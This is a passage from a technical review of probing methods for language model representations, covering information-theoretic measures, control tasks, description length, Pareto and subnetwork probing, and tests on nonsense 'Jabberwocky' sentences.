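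gain = I(T;R) − I(T;c(R)) = H(T|c(R)) − H(T|R)

With perfect probes, this gain is the information about the probed property that the rest of the sentence provides beyond the word itself. It would be the same for any network that gives different inputs different vectors, so it describes the language rather than the network.

Pimentel and colleagues estimated the gain for multilingual BERT in eleven languages. For each estimate, they trained 50 MLPs with randomly chosen settings, kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on held-out data, and evaluated it on the test sentences. In the dependency task, the probe predicted the relation between a word and its head from their vectors. The table gives results for six of the languages, in bits. Some gains differ by 0.01 from the difference between the columns because of rounding.

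| Language | Part of speech: H(T) | Left given BERT | Left given fastText | Gain | Dependency labels: H(T) | Left given BERT | Left given fastText | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 4.48 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 4.17 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Czech | 3.33 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 4.24 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| Basque | 3.17 | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 | 4.03 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
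| Tamil | 3.15 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 | 3.78 | 1.17 | 1.23 | 0.06 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 3.95 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 0.05 |

Multilingual BERT had a positive gain on part of speech in only five languages: Czech, English, Korean, Marathi and Urdu. On dependency labels, its gain was positive in all eleven languages and largest in English. As a percentage of H(T), the English gains were 4.4% for part of speech and 12.2% for dependency labels. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that multilingual BERT does not seem to encode much more about syntax than a simple baseline.

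These percentages make BERT's contribution look small because knowing the word alone removes most of H(T). In English, BERT removed about 40% of the uncertainty that fastText had left about part of speech and 55% of what it had left about dependency labels. The dependency probe's accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. The comparison also put BERT at a disadvantage, since it set a single multilingual network against separate fastText vectors for each language. The study supports the narrower conclusion that part of speech is a poor test of context.

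The negative gains cannot be real. Since fastText's vector for a word can in principle be computed from BERT's, the true gain is at least zero. But the estimated gain subtracts one probe's cross-entropy from another's, and each contains its own KL term:

true gain = estimated gain + KL of the BERT probe − KL of the fastText probe

In Turkish, the estimate of −0.13 implies that the BERT probe was at least 0.13 bits further from the best possible predictions than the fastText probe. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative gains to how hard it is to learn the necessary functions from a finite treebank. The positive gains contain errors of the same kind, of unknown size. Each probe gives a bound on the information, but subtracting one bound from the other does not give a bound on the true gain.

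Their other baselines, one-hot vectors and random vectors, show how large the errors can be. One-hot vectors have a separate position for every word, and the random vectors were fixed in advance for each word. Like fastText's vectors, both identify the word, so in theory they contain the same information about its tag. In English, however, the probes left 0.39 bits of uncertainty about the tag with fastText, 0.64 with one-hot vectors and 0.72 with random ones. Under the theorem these figures should be equal, so the differences must come from how hard it was for the probes to learn from each kind of vector, which means the experiment in effect measured ease of extraction.

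### Whether encoding and learning are different things

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, used the same equations to defend Hewitt and Liang's distinction. They wrote a probe's cross-entropy as

cross-entropy = H(T) − I(T;R) + KL

and pointed out that a low value can have two causes. The representation may contain a lot of information about the tag, which makes I(T;R) large, or the probe may have learned the task well, which makes the KL term small.

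This defence works better for comparing two representations than for a single score. KL cannot fall below zero, so a probe cannot make up for missing information by learning well, and a low cross-entropy on new sentences requires both an informative representation and a probe that learned well. But the theorem implies that I(T;R) is the same for a trained network and an untrained one, so any difference between their probes' scores must come from the KL term, which measures how close each probe came to the best possible predictions. Most researchers who compared networks wanted to know about this difference, which Pimentel and colleagues had treated as estimation error.

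Zhu and Rudzicz also argued that control tasks and control functions are nearly equivalent. If selectivity is measured in cross-entropy instead of accuracy, both methods estimate an amount of information, and the error of each is, up to a constant, the difference between two KL terms. The proof assumes that the control labels are independent of the representation. Hewitt and Liang's labels are not independent of it, because they depend on the word, which the representation identifies, so the proof does not cover the control task as they designed it.

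The experimental support is also weak. Zhu and Rudzicz trained part-of-speech probes on multilingual BERT with over 10,000 combinations of settings, and ranked the combinations by selectivity and by gain. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They describe the two criteria as highly correlated because these figures are similar to the correlations between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same criterion, but those were also low, from 0.06 to 0.18. The two criteria did lead to similar rules of thumb, such as using small probes and a little weight decay. Belinkov overstated the evidence in a review by reporting that the two had been shown to be almost equivalent "both theoretically and empirically".

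### Information that a limited observer can use

Another reply was that mutual information is the wrong quantity to measure. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use encrypted messages to illustrate the problem. The messages contain as much information about an enemy's plans as the original text, because an observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are useless to anyone without the key.

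Xu and colleagues define usable information relative to a family V of predictors that the observer is allowed to use, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty that remains for this observer is the lowest average cross-entropy that any member of V can reach:

H_V(T|R) = minimum over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(correct tag, given R)

The usable information, often called V-information, is the reduction in uncertainty from receiving R:

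I_V(R→T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T|R)

V-information equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible function. With a smaller family, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, and computation can create usable information, as decrypting a message does for a human reader. Similarly, BERT may turn a sentence into vectors from which a linear probe can predict tags that it could not predict from the words alone. Limiting the probe is part of the definition of V-information, whereas on Pimentel and colleagues' account it only made the estimate worse.

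Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, estimates of which are known to be unreliable when computed between long vectors and labels. Xu and colleagues proved an upper limit on the error in estimating usable information, which depends on the complexity of the family V and the number of examples. For many common families, quadrupling the number of examples roughly halves this limit.

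Hewitt and colleagues applied this theory to probes in 2021. They compared BERT with a function that gives each sentence a unique whole number. The two outputs have the same mutual information with any property of the sentence, but only BERT's is very useful. Hewitt and colleagues concluded that estimating mutual information "is not the goal of probing", whereas Pimentel and colleagues had concluded that probing for syntax was not meaningful.

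Their conditional probing, which had reduced the apparent lead of ELMo's first layer in tagging, estimates usable information beyond a baseline B:

I_V(R→T | B) = H_V(T|B) − H_V(T|B,R)

Pimentel and colleagues defined the gain as the information a representation adds beyond the control vector, but they estimated it by comparing one probe on BERT's vectors with another on fastText's. A single probe that receives both vectors can give a different result. Suppose that a representation encodes a word's part of speech only when it is unusual for that word, as when *play* is a noun in a text where it is mostly a verb. A probe on this representation alone would score below a probe on the word vectors, because such cases are rare. A probe that receives both can take the usual parts of speech from the word vector and the exceptions from the representation.

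Conditional probing would probably have removed most of the negative gains, because a probe given both vectors can set the weights on BERT's vector to zero. Its best possible performance is therefore no worse than with fastText alone, though overfitting could still produce a small negative gain.

Results still depend on the choice of V, the family of allowed probes. Hewitt and colleagues treat the family as a hypothesis about the form in which a network stores a property, and they deliberately don't say which family is right. Using large MLPs instead of linear probes might change the ranking of the same layers, and a large enough family would bring back the equal-information result.

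Conditional scores can also mislead when the data changes. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) tested small transformers trained to combine the results of several studies, a task in which they must infer how much the studies truly differ. On noisier data, the share of the target's variance that a linear probe could extract beyond a simple baseline fell from 0.58 to 0.31. Most of this drop was due to the data rather than the network, because the share that a linear method could predict from the full input, beyond the same baseline, also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. The network's vectors still provided about 95% of what was available. Garg therefore recommends reporting a probe's score on a scale from a floor, which simple inputs can already predict, to a ceiling set by the full input. This ceiling follows from the data-processing inequality, which had seemed to make probing pointless.

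### Information that depends on how much data the probe has seen

Usable information describes the best probe in a family, but not how many labelled examples it takes to find that probe. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, put the examples into the definition. They imagine an agent that starts with prior beliefs about how tags relate to vectors and updates them after seeing a dataset d of labelled words. The Bayesian mutual information is the amount by which the vector improves the agent's predictions:

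I_θ(R→T | d) = H_θ(T | d) − H_θ(T | R, d)

Both terms on the right are cross-entropies. They measure the agent's beliefs against the true frequencies, so an agent that is confidently wrong has a high cross-entropy.

Seeing more data can increase this kind of information, and so can processing the input. BERT's representation of a sentence may therefore give the agent more information than the sentence itself does. Information can also be negative. Suppose two people each roll a fair four-sided die, and an agent has to predict one result. At first it gives each number a probability of 1/4, so its average log loss is 2 bits. Then it sees the other die and wrongly believes that the dice tend to match, so it gives the matching number a probability of 2/5 and the others 1/5 each. Its average log loss rises to 2.07 bits. The second die has therefore given the agent about −0.07 bits of information,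 although the ordinary mutual information between the dice is zero.

Pimentel and Cotterell chose priors under which a vector provides no information before the agent has seen any labels. With unlimited data, the measure approaches ordinary mutual information if the agent's family of beliefs includes the true probabilities, and usable information if it does not. They wrote that the 2020 analysis had covered only this limit, where probing is "not fully sensible", because with unlimited data and computation there would be no point in using a pretrained network. Both had helped make the original argument, so this is close to a concession. The theorem still holds, but they no longer treat its quantity as the one to measure.

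In experiments on English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish, they trained probes on 50 dataset sizes, from a single labelled word to the whole treebank. For part of speech in English, the random word vectors gave much less information than fastText at first, but the gap slowly narrowed as the data grew, as the theory predicts for two sets of vectors that both identify the word. In English, information was easier to extract from ALBERT, a smaller variant of BERT, than from BERT or RoBERTa. In the other three languages, multilingual BERT did about as well as fastText.

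For dependency labels in English, BERT and its relatives gave negative information when labels were very scarce, while fastText was already useful. Pimentel and Cotterell explain that with weak priors and long vectors, the agent overfits the few examples it has. The ranking of two representations can reverse as the dataset grows, which a single score on the full treebank would not show.

The agents in these experiments were close to ordinary probes. Exact Bayesian updating was infeasible for an MLP, so Pimentel and Cotterell used the single most probable set of weights, which they found by training with weight decay. In effect, they drew learning curves like Zhang and Bowman's, but with many more points and a theory of where the curves should end. Description length, another measure of ease of extraction from the same period, combines the losses along such a curve into a single number.

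### Testing the theorem's assumptions

The assumption that all vectors differ holds up well, even though Pimentel and colleagues ignored the limited precision of computer arithmetic. BERT accepts at most 512 word pieces from a vocabulary of 30,000, which allows about 2^7,600 different inputs. A vector of 768 numbers with 32 bits each has 2^24,576 possible values. There are far more possible vectors than inputs, so every input could have its own, though this count doesn't guarantee it.

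Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, studied decoder-only transformers, the left-to-right design behind GPT-2 and Llama. They proved that two different prompts can share a final vector only for an exceptional set of weights, because the vectors change smoothly with the weights. Randomly initialized weights have zero probability of falling in this set, and gradient descent does not move them into it. In about five billion comparisons per model, they found no two prompts with the same vector.

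The proof does not cover BERT, and for left-to-right models it concerns the last token's vector. In these models, a word's vector is computed without the words after it. GPT-2 therefore computes the same vector for *man* in *The old man the boats*, where it is a verb, and in *The old man slept*, where it is a noun. The equal-information result holds for all the sentence's vectors together and for the last one, but a probe given only the vector for *man* has less information than the whole sentence provides.

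The proof also assumes exact real numbers. von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, tested Llama and Qwen models and found no identical vectors at full precision or when the internal values were rounded to 8 bits. Rounding them to 4 bits produced a few identical vectors, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found none when they rounded the weights to 4 bits, but this leaves the computed vectors precise. Identical vectors seem to appear only when the vectors themselves are severely rounded.

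Unlimited data and a perfect probe are much less realistic. The theorem is true without them, but nobody can turn it into a measurement. A perfect probe would have to recover the sentence from the vector and then analyse it as well as possible. Nikolaou and colleagues did the recovery with an algorithm that guesses each token in turn, runs the network on the guess and checks whether the resulting vector matches. Using every token's vector from one layer of GPT-2, it recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in 28 seconds on average. An ordinary probe has no access to the network and must learn everything from labelled examples. Nikolaou and colleagues write that missing information is not the cause when probes fail on such models. For the same reason, a successful probe is not evidence that training put the information there.

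In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), including Pimentel, found that the problem extends to a stricter kind of test. Researchers replace part of a network's internal state with the same part from another input, and check whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. They choose a map that determines which part to swap. Sutter and colleagues proved, under fairly mild assumptions, that any network can be matched to any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex. In one experiment, they obtained a perfect match with a randomly initialised language model that could not do the task. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match.

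## Measuring the effort a probe needs, 2020 to 2022

Zhang and Bowman had separated trained networks from untrained ones by giving the probe less data, and Hewitt and Liang had separated real tags from random labels by giving it fewer hidden units. In both cases, the size of the gap depended on how much they reduced the data or hidden units. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that does not require choosing the size of such a reduction. It measures, in bits, both how well a probe predicts the labels and how much effort it takes to reach that performance.

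### Sending labels to Bob

Suppose Alice has the representations of some words and their part-of-speech tags, while Bob has only the representations. Alice wants to send Bob the tags in as few bits as possible. If they both had the same trained probe, Alice could use short codes for tags to which the probe gives high probability. A tag with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, or 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 0.15 bits for 0.9. The length of the whole message would be the probe's cross-entropy summed over all the words.

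Bob cannot have the probe yet, because training it requires the tags he is waiting for. Alice therefore has to convey the probe too, and the description length of the tags includes the bits needed to do so. Voita and Titov compute this description length in two ways.

In the online code, Alice and Bob first agree on the probe's design, its random starting weights and the training procedure. Alice sends a small block of tags without using a probe. Both of them train on this block and get identical probes, which Alice uses to encode the next block and Bob to decode it. They then retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the tags. The total is

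L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(block i+1)

where K is the number of possible tags, t₁ is the number of tags in the first block, and p_i(block i+1) is the probability that a probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct tags of the next block. The sum runs over every block after the first. Voita and Titov start with 0.1% of the data and roughly double the total each time, so the last block is half of the dataset.

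This invented example has 16 words and four possible tags. Each percentage is the probability that the current probe gives to a word's correct tag.

| Block | Trained network: probability | Bits | Untrained network: probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words 1–2 | 25% (no probe yet) | 4.0 | 25% (no probe yet) | 4.0 |
| Words 3–4 | 50% | 2.0 | 25% | 4.0 |
| Words 5–8 | 80% | 1.3 | 50% | 4.0 |
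| Words 9–16 | 90% | 1.2 | 80% | 2.6 |
| Total | | 8.5 | | 14.6 |

After training on all 16 words, the two probes might predict new tags equally well, and comparing their final accuracy would then show no difference. The untrained network's code is still 6.1 bits longer because its probe learned more slowly. The length of the online code is, in effect, the area under a learning curve that plots the probe's loss against the number of labels it has seen. Encoding the 16 tags without a probe would take 32 bits, so the trained network's vectors compress them by a factor of 3.8 and the untrained network's by 2.2.

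The variational code sends the probe's weights directly. Sending them as ordinary numbers would be hopeless, since an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units has about two million weights, and at 32 bits each they would cost over ten times as much as sending all the treebank's training tags without a probe. Most weights do not need that much precision, however. Alice and Bob agree in advance on a prior α, a probability distribution over the weights, and training produces a second distribution β that shows how precisely each weight has to be set. The cost is

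L_var = KL(β‖α) − average over β of Σ log₂ p(correct tag)

The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the probe, and the second is the number needed to encode the tags using the probe. A weight that can vary widely without harming the predictions stays close to the prior and adds almost no bits. Voita and Titov chose a prior that favours removing whole units, so training also shrinks the probe to the size that the task needs. The variational code therefore automates the reduction of the hidden layer that Hewitt and Liang did by hand. The online code extends Zhang and Bowman's experiments with smaller samples.

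### Real tags and random labels

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's comparison of real part-of-speech tags with a control task that gives each word type a fixed random tag. They used the larger of the two MLP probes that had shown low selectivity. The table gives description lengths in thousands of bits (kbits). Layer 0 is ELMo's context-free layer.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real | Accuracy: random | Variational code: real | Variational code: random | Online code: real | Online code: random |
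|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 | 115 | 717 |

On layer 1 the accuracies differ by less than six points, but encoding the random labels takes more than five times as many bits as encoding the real tags. The probe for the random labels also stayed larger after pruning, which cut its two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 272 and 260, compared with 55 and 35 in the probe for the real tags.

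On layer 0 the probe is more accurate on the random labels than on the real tags, but it needs more bits to learn the random labels. These accuracies are reasonable, although Voita and Titov describe accuracy as wrong here and description length as correct. A context-free vector is enough to determine a word's random label but not always its real tag, so the maximum possible accuracy is lower for the real tags. Accuracy does not show that the probe has to learn the random labels one word at a time.

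Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs, with one or two hidden layers of between 50 and 1,000 units. On layer 0, accuracy was higher for random labels than for real tags in every design except the two with 50 units. The description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten designs. The real tags' description length also varied little across designs, from 159 to 163 kbits in the variational code. The description length for random labels varied more, and on layer 2 it ranged from 696 to 1,016 kbits in the online code.

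Description length also ranked the two recurrent layers more consistently. The probe was more accurate on layer 1 with one random seed (97.48% against 97.31%) and on layer 2 with another (97.48% against 97.38%), but layer 1 had the shorter code with all five seeds. Selectivity ranked the layers in the opposite order, but a short code has the same weakness here as high accuracy. The tags may be easier to learn from layer 1 partly because the probe can use the identity of the word.

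### Random weights

For their second test, Voita and Titov used seven edge-probing tasks, in which the probe labels one or two marked spans of a sentence. Like Tenney and colleagues, they compared ELMo with a version that kept its trained word vectors but had random matrices above them. The results below are for the first recurrent layer, and online code lengths are in kbits.

| Task | Accuracy: word vectors | Accuracy: random ELMo | Accuracy: trained ELMo | Code: word vectors | Code: random ELMo | Code: trained ELMo |
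|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3 | 95.7 | 97.8 | 462 | 294 | 192 |
| Constituents | 75.9 | 77.6 | 86.4 | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 |
| Dependencies | 80.9 | 90.3 | 94.0 | 175 | 106 | 74 |
| Entities | 92.3 | 93.5 | 95.0 | 40 | 35 | 27 |
| Semantic roles | 81.1 | 84.4 | 91.9 | 381 | 365 | 212 |
| Coreference | 89.9 | 90.7 | 92.9 | 60 | 65 | 51 |
| Relations | 55.8 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 15.9 | 11.8 | 8.8 |

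Trained ELMo gives a shorter code than random ELMo on every task. On the constituents task, the random network saves 68 kbits compared with the word vectors and the trained network saves 579 kbits, which is strong evidence that training made phrase labels much easier to extract.

For part of speech, switching from accuracy to code length matters less than it seems to. An accuracy of 95.7% means almost twice as many errors as 97.8%, while the code lengths differ by a factor of only 1.5. Random ELMo achieves 68% of trained ELMo's improvement over the word vectors in accuracy, and 62% in bits. For dependencies, the shares are 72% and 68%. Voita and Titov write that the random network gains at most half as much from context as the trained one, which is true of the compression factors in this table but not of the bits saved. The two measures differ much more on semantic roles, where the share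 is 31% in accuracy and only 9% in bits.

The two codes also agree less closely than Voita and Titov suggest. They usually rank the representations in the same order, but on constituents random ELMo achieves 53% of the trained network's saving with the variational code and 12% with the online code. This may be because the variational probe trains on the whole dataset from the start, so a slow start doesn't lengthen its code. On coreference, the variational code is slightly shorter for the random second layer (54.3 kbits) than for the trained one (56.8 kbits).

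The two random layers had almost identical codes on every task, which Voita and Titov take as a sign that differences between layers come from the training objective. But Zhang and Bowman had found a clear difference between the layers of an untrained LSTM, so the result probably depends on how the random weights are chosen.

### Dependence on the size of the dataset

In the invented example above, the untrained network's probe starts slowly and then catches up. If it then overtook the other probe, the ranking by description length could depend on the size of the dataset. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) made this objection in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, using the learning curve. An ordinary test score is the height of the curve at one dataset size n, description length is the area under the curve from zero to n, and mutual information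 depends on where the curve ends up with unlimited data. Rankings by test score or description length can therefore change as n grows.

They tested this on ELMo's layers with the part-of-speech data that Voita and Titov had used. Their unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

| Labelled words | Measure | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 461 | Loss per word | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
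| 461 | Description length | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| 474,838 | Loss per word | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 474,838 | Description length | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |

With 461 words, the context-free layer has the shortest code, even though the probe on layer 1 already predicts slightly better. With the full dataset, layer 1 does much better. A researcher with a small treebank could conclude from the description length that context adds nothing useful for tagging.

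Whitney and colleagues proposed to fix the quality of the probe instead of the size of the dataset. The user chooses a loss ε that counts as solving the task. Their surplus description length is

Σ max(0, L(n) − ε), for n = 1, 2, 3, …

where L(n) is the expected loss of a probe trained on n labels. It is the area between the learning curve and a horizontal line at ε. A simpler version, the ε sample complexity, is the number of labels needed to bring the loss down to ε. With ε set to 0.1 nats, layer 1 needed about 238,000 words and layer 2 about 475,000, while layer 0 had not reached the threshold when the data ran out. With only 461 words, no layer reached it, so the method gives only a lower bound for each.

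This makes the choice explicit, but the ranking can still depend on the threshold ε. In an example from Whitney and colleagues, the label is whether the number of 1s among certain bits of a string is even or odd. One representation is a copy of the label that is sometimes wrong, and the other is the string itself. The copy gives useful predictions at once, but more examples don't improve them, while the string allows perfect prediction after enough examples. The copy therefore ranks higher under a lenient threshold and the string under a strict one.

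### Dependence on the probe and its training

All of these measures also depend on the learning algorithm, including the probe's design, starting weights and training procedure. Voita and Titov tried ten designs, all MLPs, so the stability they found may not extend to other kinds of probe. The variational code also depends on the prior. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) pointed out that someone can always "hack" this prior to make a favoured probe look simple. They noted that the online code avoids this problem because it depends on the probabilities a probe produces and not on its weights.

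Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021) let each representation have the probe that suits it best. In *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, they scored each pair of representation and probe by its Bayesian evidence, the probability that the probe gives to all the labels, averaged over the prior on its weights. The negative logarithm of the evidence is a description length. The evidence is low if the probe is too simple, and also if it is too flexible, because a flexible probe spreads its probability over many possible labellings. For each representation, they searched linear probes and MLPs with many strengths of weight decay and kept the highest evidence.

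On tasks about individual words and dependency labels, an MLP usually won, which is evidence against using linear probes by default. BERT was better than fastText on dependency labels in all six languages, while fastText was better on tense and on every word-level task in Turkish. Immer and colleagues also write that random representations never beat pretrained ones on their 28 tasks, and say this solves the puzzle of untrained networks. But they used a new random vector for every token, which contains no information about the word, unlike the vectors of Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM.

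*Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching* (2023) computes an online code with several probes and switches between them as the data grows, so that a simple probe can encode the early labels and a more complex one the later labels. The result still depends on which probes are available.

### Accuracy plotted against complexity

Pimentel and Cotterell had helped to prove that accuracy alone could not distinguish representations in the limit. In *Pareto Probing*, they and their co-authors argued that probe simplicity alone could not either. If only the simplest probes count, the best representation is often a one-hot vector, because very simple probes can use little more than the word's identity, and a one-hot vector gives it in the most convenient form.

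Pimentel and colleagues trained many probes on each representation and plotted accuracy against complexity. A probe is on the Pareto frontier if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The area under the frontier, called the Pareto hypervolume, summarises the plot in one number, although they recommend showing the curve as well.

"Pareto Probing" measured the complexity of linear probes by the rank of the weight matrix and by its nuclear norm, a measure of the matrix's size that is easier to limit during training. For MLPs, it used the number of labels the probe could memorise after the training labels were shuffled. Unlike in a control task, each token gets its own label and the probe is scored on its training data.

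Pimentel and colleagues got a strange result for part of speech when they measured probe complexity by the nuclear norm. FastText and one-hot vectors beat BERT at every level of complexity in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. The one-hot vectors had an advantage because they were the only ones that training could adjust, and the norm of the probe's matrix does not seem to include them. But the researchers mainly attributed the result to how easy the task was. A dictionary of each word's most common tag was right for 72% to 87% of words in the five languages they tested, which left little for BERT to add.

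They then replaced tagging with full dependency parsing, in which the probe must find each word's head. They removed the LSTM from a standard parser so that any information about context had to come from the representations. BERT's hypervolume in English was 0.57, compared with 0.40 for fastText and 0.39 for fixed random word vectors. BERT also led fastText in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but not in Marathi (0.25 against 0.27). Changing the task thus revealed more of BERT's advantage than changing the measure did. However, they did not test an untrained BERT, so the gap includes whatever the architecture adds by combining information across words.

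### Removing weights instead of adding a probe

A more radical way to keep a probe from learning the task is to add as little to the network as possible. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, searched for a part of BERT that already performs the task. Their probe learns a mask that sets some of BERT's weights to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. During the search, each mask entry can take values between zero and one so that ordinary training can adjust it, and a penalty encourages zeros. A small classifier on top converts the output into labels.

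They compared the mask with an MLP probe on BERT and on two untrained versions, one with random weights above the trained word vectors and the other with random weights throughout. Dependency parsing scores are the share of words with the correct head and label, and entity scores are F1.

| Task and probe | Trained BERT | Random above word vectors | Entirely random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, mask | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
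| Part of speech, MLP | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| Dependency parsing, mask | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Dependency parsing, MLP | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Named entities, mask | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| Named entities, MLP | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |

The mask scores higher than the MLP on trained BERT in all three tasks. On random networks, it scores clearly lower only for named entities and for parsing with an entirely random network, though Cao and colleagues write that it scores lower on random networks without limiting the claim to these cases. On part of speech, the mask scores slightly higher than the MLP on both random versions.

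To compare complexity, they counted one bit for each entry in the mask. BERT has 72 large weight matrices, so a mask that can only keep or remove whole matrices takes 72 bits. The probe still did well on tagging and parsing with 72 bits, whereas the MLP's accuracy fell sharply at about 20,000 bits. The count leaves out the classifier on top, which both methods share and which has more than 12,000 weights for tagging. The 72 bits therefore measure only the complexity of adapting BERT to the classifier.

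The masks also allowed a comparison between trained BERT and a version with random weights above the word vectors, which the pipeline study of BERT by Tenney, Das and Pavlick lacked. In trained BERT, the surviving weights for part of speech were in the lowest layers, those for dependencies were higher, and those for named entities were higher still. In the random version, the surviving weights were spread evenly over the layers. This suggests that the order comes from training. It does not show that BERT normally performs the tasks in those layers, because removing many of a network's weights changes what it computes.

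### Later use

Researchers still use description length, though it has not replaced selectivity. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) uses the online code to measure how well networks encode features of speech sounds, and *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) adopts description length because ordinary probe scores depend heavily on the probe's settings. Others have applied it beyond classification and linguistic labels. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) extends the online code to generated text to compare the description length of translation in each direction. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) includes a description-length probe in its study of methods that mark the parts of an input that matter for an answer. That study is also part of Sun's doctoral thesis,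 *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

The largest recent application is *PolyPythias*, by van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025). They studied 50 training runs of Pythia, a family of language models, in five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. They trained linear probes with the variational code on seven tasks at many points during training, and divided each codelength by the one for the same model before training. The ratio began to improve after about 1,000 training steps and levelled off at around 10,000. The timing was similar across random seeds, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one run. On part of speech, dependencies and coreference, the final ratios were similar for all sizes. On tasks such as named entities and sentiment, models with more than 100 million weights had ratios 5 to 10 percentage points lower.

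Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, apply the same idea to fine-tuning, in which the network's weights change. They want to distinguish training that brings out an ability the model already had from training that teaches a new one. Their measure is the online codelength minus the number of bits needed to encode the same number of new labels with the final model. It needs no threshold like Whitney and colleagues' ε, but it depends on the training algorithm and the order of the examples.

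Donoway and colleagues also show that this excess is close to zero for random labels, because seeing some of them doesn't help to predict others. This matters when an online code is combined with a control task. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), which probes a model for forecasting time series, replaces the real labels with uniformly random ones and treats substantial compression as a sign of memorisation. If each example has its own random label, no probe can compress the labels, however much it can memorise, because the online code always tests the probe on labels it has not seen. Hewitt and Liang's control task avoids this problem by assigning one label to each word type.

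Other recent studies use selectivity alone. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) cites Voita and Titov on the problem that probes can do well on random labels, but checks for it with control tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the control task to a model's step-by-step reasoning by giving every state at the same position the same random label, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the position. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, selectivity was negative throughout training for the length and depth of dependencies, because labels tied to word types were easier to decode than the real ones. Its steady rise as the models trained was still informative.

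Later papers also use subnetwork probing. For example, *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) trains the same kind of mask to find the part of a transformer that performs a task. Pareto curves seem to be less widely used, perhaps because they require dozens of probes for every representation.

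## Whether probes find syntax and whether the network uses it, 2020 to 2023

High selectivity or a short description length is evidence that a property is easy to extract from a network's vectors, but the probe may still rely on something that is only correlated with the property. For example, a probe might link *running* to *office* because people run offices. Even if a probe reads the property itself, the network may not use it. From 2020, researchers designed experiments to test for each of these problems.

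### Syntax without familiar words

In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) tested probes on sentences that are grammatical but make no sense, like Chomsky's *Colourless green ideas sleep furiously*. They took the test sentences of an English treebank and replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words in the same grammatical form. They called the results Jabberwocky sentences, after Lewis Carroll's poem. For example, *Soon she was running the office* might become *Trelf she was blonking the sprole*. The syntax tree stays the same, and words such as *she* and *the* still give clues to it, but the invented words have no meaning that could help a probe find it.

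Hall Maudslay and Cotterell trained two probes on ordinary sentences, using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe predicts how far apart two words are in the syntax tree. The perceptron probe predicts the same kind of distance, but it is trained to get the links of the tree right. If the probes relied only on syntax, they should do as well on the nonsense sentences as on ordinary ones.

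Both probes did worse with all three models. The perceptron probe's share of correct links fell by an average of 15.4 points, although with BERT it still scored 20.4 points above a baseline that combined context-free word vectors with word positions. The structural probe's score was the rank correlation between predicted and true distances, and its baseline ignored the words and gave every sentence of the same length the same tree. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, below the 0.584 that comes from linking each word to the next.

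Hall Maudslay and Cotterell concluded that the probes use cues from meaning, so their scores are not good evidence about syntax. They made no claim about what the models encode, because they had too few invented words to train a probe on nonsense sentences, and such a probe might do better. They also pointed out that these probes have little to predict. Five words can form only 125 trees without labels or directions, compared with over a billion when each link has a direction and one of 36 labels.

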